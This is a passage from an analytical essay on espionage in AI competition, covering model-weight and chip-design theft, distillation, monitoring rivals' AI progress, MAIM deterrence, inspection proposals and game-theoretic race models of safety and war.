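| A model's answers (distillation) | Training material for another model | A model to train, computing power |

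Computing power is the hardest of these to steal, because it consists of buildings full of machines. Skill is also hard to steal, because much of what a good research team knows, such as which experiments are worth running, is not written down. A state can recruit people who have this knowledge, but it may not trust them, and their former colleagues will notice they have left.

The usefulness of stolen methods depends on where progress comes from. If a few simple ideas account for most of a laboratory's lead, one well-placed spy could pass them on in an afternoon. If the lead comes mostly from using more computing power, the same spy would achieve much less. Even then, large training runs depend on many small engineering choices, which a large enough set of documents could reveal.

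Stealing an AI model may also shift power for less time than stealing a bomb design, which still works decades later. Suppose B is a year behind A in AI and makes eight months of progress for every twelve that A makes. If B steals A's best model, it catches up at once. But at its old pace, it will be four months behind after one year and a full year behind again after three. The theft has a lasting effect only if B can repeat it or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

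Leading AI laboratories restrict access to their model weights and watch for unusual transfers, which should stop many criminals and careless employees. But none has publicly shown that it could keep out a major intelligence service willing to spend years trying.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI company was committed by an employee. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, founded another, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by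 copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove either, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

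In September, Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, and he is appealing his conviction, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

The case is good evidence that one employee could copy a great deal without much skill. It offers little evidence that China's AI programme gained anything, and the court found no proof that Ding was working for the Chinese state. The kind of information he took still matters because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. A detailed account of how to build and connect such chips could weaken those restrictions, much as the plutonium design weakened the effort to control uranium, although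 China would still have to manufacture the chips.

### Distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone breaking into a laboratory. In September 2026 the United States accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.

Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company that ignores these terms may be breaking a contract. Distillation is not always espionage either, since a company that sells its model's answers to the public is not keeping them secret. It looks more like theft if the buyer uses false identities to get around a ban.

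China has defended distillation as a standard technique. Accounts differ on how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. If distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, American companies could win back much of their lead by controlling access to their models more tightly. If it is only one of several reasons, tighter control would leave the gap narrow, and the accusations would mostly make relations worse.

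Unlike the theft of weights, distillation works only on models that a rival can query, so a rival cannot distil one that a laboratory keeps for its own use. Distillation can therefore help a rival follow the leader, but it does little to help the rival get ahead.

### When a shorter lead prevents war

One argument for tolerating theft is that it limits how long any state can dominate the others. We can test this with the earlier example of a commitment problem, in which A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.6 this year to 0.8 next year and stays there. B attacks now because fighting is worth 3 to it, while waiting is worth at most 1.9.

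Suppose A's new strength comes from a technology that B is certain to steal a year after A gets it, which would return A's chance of winning to 0.6. B might then hold the whole territory this year, nothing next year, and 0.3 of it every year after. This is worth 1 + 0 + 2.43 = 3.43 to B today, so B can accept a deal. A has no reason to attack during its one strong year either, since war would be worth 7 to A and peace 7.3.

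The result changes if the technology gives A a bigger advantage. If it raised A's chance of winning to 0.9, war during that year would be worth 8 to A, and A would attack before B could steal the technology. B can foresee this, and waiting would be worth at most 1 to B, so B attacks this year.

| A's chance of winning with the technology | Does B steal it a year later? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | B attacks before A has it |
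| 0.8 | Yes | Peace |
| 0.9 | No | B attacks before A has it |
| 0.9 | Yes | B attacks before A has it |

Theft prevents war here only when the lead is too small to be worth fighting to keep. With a larger lead, the prospect of theft gives A a reason to hurry, and B's fear of that is enough to start the war. Bas and Coe similarly conclude, in a more general setting, that war can begin before either side has a technology if one expects the other to attack after getting it.

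Bas and Coe see the same hurry in the Musket Wars, fought among Maori tribes in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. The northern tribes got muskets from European traders first. In Bas and Coe's reading, these tribes attacked their southern neighbours at once because they knew European ships would soon bring muskets to others. By some estimates, the wars reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. But muskets also made raiding much easier, so the northern tribes might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their advantage.

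Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be closer to the 0.8 or the 0.9. Bas and Coe argue that this kind of ignorance makes war less likely, because most new technologies have modest effects and a state that cannot foresee the next one has little reason to fight over it. This effect would weaken if one country demonstrated an AI system with obvious military value.

### When catching up makes a race safer

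Theft also affects the risk that a hurried developer causes a disaster. In the model Stafford and colleagues use, two states race to deploy a technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state can deploy or wait to learn more. A state that deploys a version at the limit of its knowledge improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which measures the enmity between the states.

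*Safety Not Guaranteed* mainly finds that a hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning will cut corners on safety, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it cuts corners only if it catches up.

The next table applies the model's rules to an example whose numbers are not from the paper. Deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge causes a disaster 10 percent of the time, and deploying one step below that limit does so 1 percent of the time. The laggard's only version wins 10 percent of the times it gets to act. The leader's safer version wins 19 percent of the time, and its riskier version 20 percent. Each state has a 10 percent chance of moving up a level in each period.

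| Enmity (e) | Risk of disaster if B starts one level behind | Risk if B starts level with A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.4 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 3.7% |

At low or moderate enmity, B waits when it is behind, and helping it catch up either increases the risk slightly or makes no difference. At an enmity of 0.7, B gambles when it is behind, because otherwise it will probably lose. If it draws level, it can use the safer version and still have an even chance of winning.

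A partial theft can have the opposite effect. Suppose B starts another level down, with nothing it can deploy. With enmity at 0.7, the risk of disaster is about 7 percent. If B then steals enough to deploy a crude version, the risk rises to 21 percent. It falls to 3.7 percent only if B steals enough to catch up completely. Stafford and colleagues argue that a world without secrets could likewise bring two hostile rivals level or turn a harmless laggard into a dangerous one. They also suspect that each additional competitor would increase the risk.

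A bigger problem with applying this to theft is that the model treats capability and understanding as one thing. A state that catches up through its own research learns how to use the technology safely along the way. Copying an AI model's weights gives a state the capability without the experience of building and testing it, and the state may remove safeguards that its rival added. It would be more like a laggard deploying something it barely understands. Stealing a laboratory's safety research would fit the hopeful case much better, but a spy service would probably prioritize the weights.

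### What theft does to relations

In the model, enmity between states also stays constant, but the discovery of a theft may increase it. In 1946 the exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, may have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.

Sceptics reply that even allies spy on each other and that official anger is largely a ritual. In a race for a powerful technology, they argue, hostility would come mainly from the fear of losing, and spying might add little to it. They are probably right about spying that governments already expect. Their argument is less convincing when a government finds a spy where it thought there was none, because it then has to revise its view of what its rival knows and how far that rival will go. The victim can also respond without proof that a foreign state was responsible.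 The United States put sanctions on the Chinese entities tied to Ding two months after a judge had found no such proof.

In the example, a theft that sours relations does little harm if it succeeds completely, because the risk of disaster is then 3.7 percent whether enmity is 0.4 or 0.7. If the victim discovers the theft in time to stop it, B remains as far behind as before. If the discovery also raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.7, the risk rises from 3.6 to 21 percent.

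## How much can a state learn about a rival's AI programme?

A government that wants to watch a rival's AI programme rather than copy it can learn a good deal from outside the laboratory. Satellites photograph data centres and the substations that feed them. Chip makers report their sales, although smugglers hide where some of the chips end up. Outsiders can notice when researchers change jobs or stop publishing. Anyone can test a model once a company releases it, and leading Chinese firms often publish the weights too.

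Companies also reveal what they spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A foreign analyst can estimate Anthropic's computing power from these figures, but not how much of it goes to training new models, running experiments or answering customers.

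Outsiders find it much harder to learn about a company's algorithms, its unreleased models, and how far AI is speeding up its research. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed some of this, so we can check how accurate outsiders' guesses were.

### What data centres reveal

Outsiders had mostly overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models required. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

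Satellite images can show that a data-centre campus exists and how large its power supply is, but analysts would struggle to tell from them whether it spent a few days training a model or serving customers. A few days could be enough for a large training run. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then needs about 32,000 chips for three months, or all the chips on a one-gigawatt campus for about four days.

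Some training runs are far smaller. In September 2026 the startup Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times fewer operations, for about half a million dollars, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). On the same assumptions, that run would take about 50 chips for three months, and the chips would fit in one room.

But Magic had spent a long time improving its methods first, and such research also needs computing power. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with the same labour but a tenth of the computing power advances about a third as fast. A rival's data centres may therefore still be a fair guide to how fast it can advance over several years, even though they reveal little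 about any one AI model.

### What even insiders find hard to judge

Anthropic's December progress chart included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported this to Chinese readers within hours.

Knowing about a lab's internal models can change an estimate of how fast AI is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up, but that this argument fails once internal models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

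METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, estimated that the acceleration was about twofold. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the question, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on internal models, computing power and staffing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

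METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of this evidence, but a spy who stole all of it would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have expanded its research computing to keep up with its more productive researchers. The difference would matter to a rival government because the acceleration may reinforce itself if AI is responsible, whereas a shortage of chips would slow it if extra chips are responsible.

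A stolen document could still have corrected the public account. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called a larger speed-up plausible in a confidential version. METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

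### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has also published how well its models predict text before the later stages of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Researchers give a model the beginning of a text, note the probability it assigned to the actual next word, and take the negative natural logarithm. They repeat this for every word and average the results. A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.6 would score 0.51.

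Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave the right word grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it.

A spy who had stolen this record at the end of 2025 might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had made little progress since GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, which the score leaves out. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into different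 units.

### Satellites, human sources and intrusions

| Method | What it can show | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and public records | Size and power supply of data centres | What the chips are doing, better algorithms |
| Testing released models | What the rival could do some months ago | Unreleased models |
| Human source | Plans, doubts, the existence of a secret model | Work outside the source's own team |
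| Network intrusion | Internal test results, training records, code | Whatever staff have not written down |

Counting a rival's chips is a little like counting lit windows for RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack, because both give only indirect evidence of what the rival is doing. A source who attends the meetings where a company decides what to build could learn far more, but such people are few, and a large programme may keep its teams apart so that each knows only part of the work.

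An intruder in Anthropic's network could see the figures that the company redacted. But the same access might let the intruder steal the weights or damage a training run, and a company that finds an intruder cannot easily tell what the intruder intended. Satellites pose neither threat. As algorithms improve, states thus have more reason to use the kind of spying most likely to alarm a rival.

### Deterring a bid for AI dominance

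One proposal for keeping the peace depends on this kind of information. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, covertly if possible, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to gain such dominance.

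Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which it could hardly overlook. But under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is.

A state can roughly estimate how much it needs to know about a rival's AI programme from the detection threshold for weapons programmes. If dominance is worth ten times what the project costs, and sabotage destroys only the project, deterrence requires at least a 90 percent chance of stopping the project in time. Spies who detect 95 percent of projects are not enough if sabotage works only 80 percent of the time, because the chance of stopping a project is then 76 percent.

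AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could watch each other this well. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a new algorithm that mattered more than the chips. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. A state could also publish false information to make its programme look less advanced. Anthropic's figures on the computing used for training make this criticism stronger than it was in 2025.

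According to the critique, progress may also be too fast to detect in time. If spies have a 5 percent chance each month of finding a secret project, they will find 71 percent of projects that take two years, but only 46 percent of those that take one. A twofold acceleration of research, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, could shorten a project from two years to one.

*Refining MAIM*, by the AI safety research organization MIRI, objects that the red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. It also doubts that sabotage would stop a rival's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that laboratories may become very hard to sabotage covertly, and that the threat would then rest on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

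In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) base their reply to such critics on the premise that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make this more stable. The original proposal already called for states to talk to each other, build data centres away from cities, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. It also suggested that AI could help with verification later, when projects may need less computing power and be easier to scatter. AI Frontiers answers that such AI tools might arrive too late.

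Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that fear would motivate sabotage. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria because it feared what they might produce. But if states sabotage whatever they fear, mistakes about a rival's progress become more dangerous, and better diplomatic channels only partly solve that. A reactor is also easier to recognize than a dangerous AI project. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not say for sure whether the July models had crossed a threshold the company had written itself.

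Reliable intelligence would also carry a risk. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that a state convinced it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. Both sides have a reason to cooperate as long as neither can be confident of winning. Spies could remove that uncertainty and show the losing state that it had little time left to act.

### AI as a tool for spies

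AI may also help states spy on each other. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and withheld the details. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

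The companies have not disclosed whether the weaknesses would let anyone read secret messages. If so, a spy agency that knew about them would want to use them soon, because they will lose their value as networks adopt the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to adopt them in the first half of 2027. Reading a rival's messages might also reassure a state, as NATO's plans could reassure anyone who saw them in 1983.

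Governments are also less sure of what their rivals know, because two companies found weaknesses independently. Another country's laboratory might find them too, and would have no reason to announce it. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes this uncertainty as lasting, and gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign in which hackers had access to American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023.

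AI has already made ordinary intrusions cheaper. CyberScoop reported that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but otherwise not new. It also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

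When more people can break into a network, finding an intruder there is weaker evidence that a rival state is planning something. But a government that searches its networks during a crisis will find more intruders, and may blame its rival for the work of criminals. American officials made a similar mistake in 1998, when they assumed that Iraq was behind an intrusion by teenagers.

AI could help with analysis as well. It might have examined the satellite pictures that American analysts did not get to in time before India's 1998 nuclear tests. It can also watch far more signs than people can, but a list of indicators a hundred times as long as RYaN's could produce about 300 false signs a week instead of three. Its users would need a very good way to weigh them.

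### Could inspection replace some spying?

States might avoid the most provocative spying by agreeing to share some of the information they now have to steal. Companies have begun to publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But publishing helps rivals. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss record gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

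Figures that AI companies publish voluntarily would do little to reassure a foreign government that suspected a secret programme. The government would have to trust the company's wording, and Anthropic's public and private reports in August differed on an important point. The government would also want to know about laboratories that publish nothing.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors check how companies use their computing power, and that companies then shift some of it away from making AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for that work and 19 percent to serve customers. They estimate that capping the share used for capabilities at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They do not think this would be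 enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

This approach fits the evidence from 2026 better than a limit on single training runs does. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power. McCandlish accepts that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3,200 chips for three months, so it would be easy to hide among a commercial data centre's other work.

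An auditor who checks all of a company's research computing would count the experiments as well as the final training run. The company could still gain from better algorithms, but it could not escape a limit on research computing just by keeping each run small. The auditor would need to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers in the same building, which requires access to records that outsiders rarely see.

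METR's work at Anthropic comes close to this kind of inspection. METR saw private data. Anthropic could redact METR's report, but METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organizations. An international body could work in a similar way.

Letting a rival state do the inspecting would be much harder. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. A Chinese inspector in METR's position would have seen that information, and an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory might learn just as much. Besides learning how to attack a site, as arms inspectors might, AI inspectors might learn how to build the systems they came to check.

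*Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* recommends "structured transparency", meaning checks that confirm a state is keeping to a limit without revealing how its technology works. The missile sensor that American negotiators designed in the 1980s did this for one type of weapon. The essay predicts that AI will make such checks possible more widely, but only after AI has produced software that people can prove is secure.

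Even good inspections would cover only the sites that a state declares. Its rivals would still need satellites and spies to look for undeclared sites, as the superpowers did under the SALT agreements. An AI agreement could make the search easier by banning undeclared data centres above a certain size. Rivals would not detect every training run, but a state running a large secret research programme would have to hide the buildings and their power supply for years.

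## Does knowing a rival's progress make an AI race safer?

This section concerns the risk of an accident rather than a war. Two developers race to build a powerful technology, each can go faster by spending less effort on safety, and the winner may cause a disaster that harms both. Spying affects this risk by showing a developer how close its rival is. In the race model from the discussion of theft, both sides know who is ahead. Other models cover races in which they don't.

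### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's level of safety. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

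A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − η if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η is enmity, the harm of losing. At η = 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, safety depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose μ/(2η), or 1 if that is lower.
- If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(1 + η), again up to 1.
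- If both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by a gap g, the leader chooses g/η, up to 1.

In the public case, suppose η = 0.9 and the gap is 0.09. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.1, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.01, so winning is worth less than 0.01 to it. Losing is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the laggard doesn't try. If the leader chose more safety than this, the laggard would overtake it. With a gap of 0.45, the leader can choose a safety of 0.5 without being overtaken. The chance of disaster is therefore 90 percent with the smaller gap and 50 percent with the larger one.

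The table shows the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| μ | Enmity (η) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases the more teams know. The table supports this for a team's knowledge of its own capability, but knowledge of the rival's can raise or lower the risk. It raises the risk when μ is large, meaning that teams differ a lot in capability and gain relatively little by cutting safety. Only weak teams then gamble if each knows just its own capability, so a bad outcome requires both to be weak, whereas if all capabilities are public, it requires only that the two be close. Doubling μ cuts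 the chance that both are weak to a quarter of its previous value, but cuts the chance that they are close only by about half.

Even strong teams choose less safety when they know their own capability. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.8, while a team that knows it has the highest possible capability chooses 0.76. The weakest teams take more risk because they expect to lose, slightly stronger teams must then cut safety to stay ahead of them, and so on up to the strongest team. This is hard to act on because a laboratory can hardly avoid learning how good its own models are.

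### Adding luck

In a real race, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to allow for this. Two states again choose safety, and a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5, and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

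Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three levels of knowledge. They say the public case could arise if espionage became so good that states could not keep secrets. In the limit of very high decisiveness, the leader again chooses g/η, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard chooses (1 − η) times that amount.

At lower values of m, if the two states are level, each chooses a safety of 2/(mη), capped at 1. Otherwise, their choices have no simple formula. The next table shows numerical solutions for η = 0.9, with the leader's safety first in each cell, then the laggard's.

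| Gap in capability | m = 5 | m = 20 | Very high m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0, 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.48, 0.42 | 0.15, 0.09 | 0.10, 0.01 |
| 0.45 | 0.66, 0.36 | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.05 |

Learning the gap can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. States that find they are level cut safety sharply, while a leader that finds it is well ahead can take more care. At m = 5, a laggard that learns it is far behind does not become more careful. The race gets safer because the leader takes more care and wins about two times in three.

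The paper's main conclusion is that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness (m) is high. In its example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer above m = 6. The argument is that close rivals have the most to gain from cutting safety, so they respond most when m falls and luck matters more. Safety therefore recovers faster in the public case than in the private one, where weak states keep taking risks.

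### A problem with the comparison

That conclusion depends on the paper's formula for private knowledge, which appears to be wrong when luck matters. If both states are certain to have the same capability, there is nothing to hide, so all three cases should give the same answer. With η = 1 and m = 4, the model's payoffs and the paper's formula for states that know nothing both imply a safety of 0.5, but the formula for private knowledge gives 0.35. That formula seems to apply luck to the states' capabilities, whereas the model applies it to their performance, after subtracting safety.

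The error makes private knowledge look too dangerous. At m = 5, the published formula gives a risk of about 41 percent for private knowledge, slightly more than the 39 percent for public knowledge. Solving the private case directly from the payoffs, with capability rounded to five levels, gives about 31 percent. By the same method, private knowledge is also safer at m = 3 and m = 10, and the two risks are equal in the limit. The paper's own example therefore gives no sign that lower decisiveness makes openness the safer choice.

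Openness can still be safer in other cases. In the first table, it reduces the risk from 56 to 42 percent when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. The error does not affect those figures, because they leave out luck. It also does not change the finding that ignorance is safest. At m = 5, states that know nothing about anyone's capability face a risk of about 1 percent.

### Do real races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases. In two of them, the rivals were closely matched. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. In the other two cases, the gap was large. The United States built missiles quickly because it wrongly believed it was far behind. Many states that knew they could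 not catch up with the nuclear powers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The missile case is the weakest because the United States kept building missiles after satellites had corrected its estimates, and because the size of an arsenal is a poor measure of how carefully a state develops a technology. States had other reasons to join the treaty, including access to civilian nuclear technology.

The first atomic bomb is a closer match, because some of its builders feared an accident that would have harmed everyone. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged delay for more calculations and tests. The team found ignition very unlikely and went ahead, though some members were still worried. They hurried partly because they feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany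 would fail to build one.

Better intelligence about Germany might therefore have slowed the project, but a note by Emery-Xu and colleagues cites evidence against this. Former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg's account is that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the project had its own momentum, and the United States had other uses for the bomb. The model can't account for this, because its states cut safety only to beat a rival.

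The paper also uses the atomic bomb to show the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb and put speed first. But it had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness, and this case can't be used to separate their effects.

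### When only one side spies

In the model, states know either everything or nothing about each other's capability, but real spying is usually one-sided and often wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model the choice to spy, which they leave to later work, so what follows is an inference from their payoffs.

Suppose everyone knows A's capability, and B is equally likely to be level with A or 0.45 behind. Only B knows which. Enmity is 0.9 and m is 5.

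| What A knows | A's safety if B is level / behind | B's safety if level / behind | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about B | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 47% |
| B's capability, and B is unaware of the spying | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 48% |
| B's capability, and B knows about the spying | 0.44 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 50% |

Spying makes A more careful when B is behind, but this is outweighed by the safety A cuts when it learns that B is level and so a serious rival. If B knows that A has found out, B cuts safety as well. Spying that both sides know about is therefore worse here than secret spying, contrary to the argument that satellites keep the peace because everyone knows about them. The differences are small, though, and other gaps between A and B could give a different result.

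Mistaken intelligence could matter more. In the race without luck, a leader with an advantage of 0.45 would choose a safety level of 0.5. If its spies exaggerate the rival's progress and report a gap of only 0.09, it will choose 0.1, and the risk of disaster will rise from 50 to 90 percent. Intelligence agencies have some reason to err in this direction, since a government is likely to blame them more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Much of what outsiders can see of an AI programme, such as its data centres, is also only loosely related to its progress.

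If spies underestimate the rival, the leader takes more care than its lead allows and may lose the race. That is bad for the leader, and it makes everyone else safer only if the rival is careful too.

### Other simplifications

The model fixes each state's capability from the start, and a state cannot use what it learns to invest more, steal the rival's work, attack the rival or offer it a deal. Some of these omissions affect whether a wide gap makes the race safer. It does in this model, because the leader can slow down, but in the earlier models of preventive war a wide and growing gap leads the weaker state to attack.

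In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This does not fit AI very well, because a developer that is behind may also test dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which overall safety depends partly on the loser. Each state then gains less from its own caution and relies more on its rival's. When states know nothing about anyone's capability, with μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and very high decisiveness, they choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's safety counts. If both states' safety counts equally, they choose 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent.

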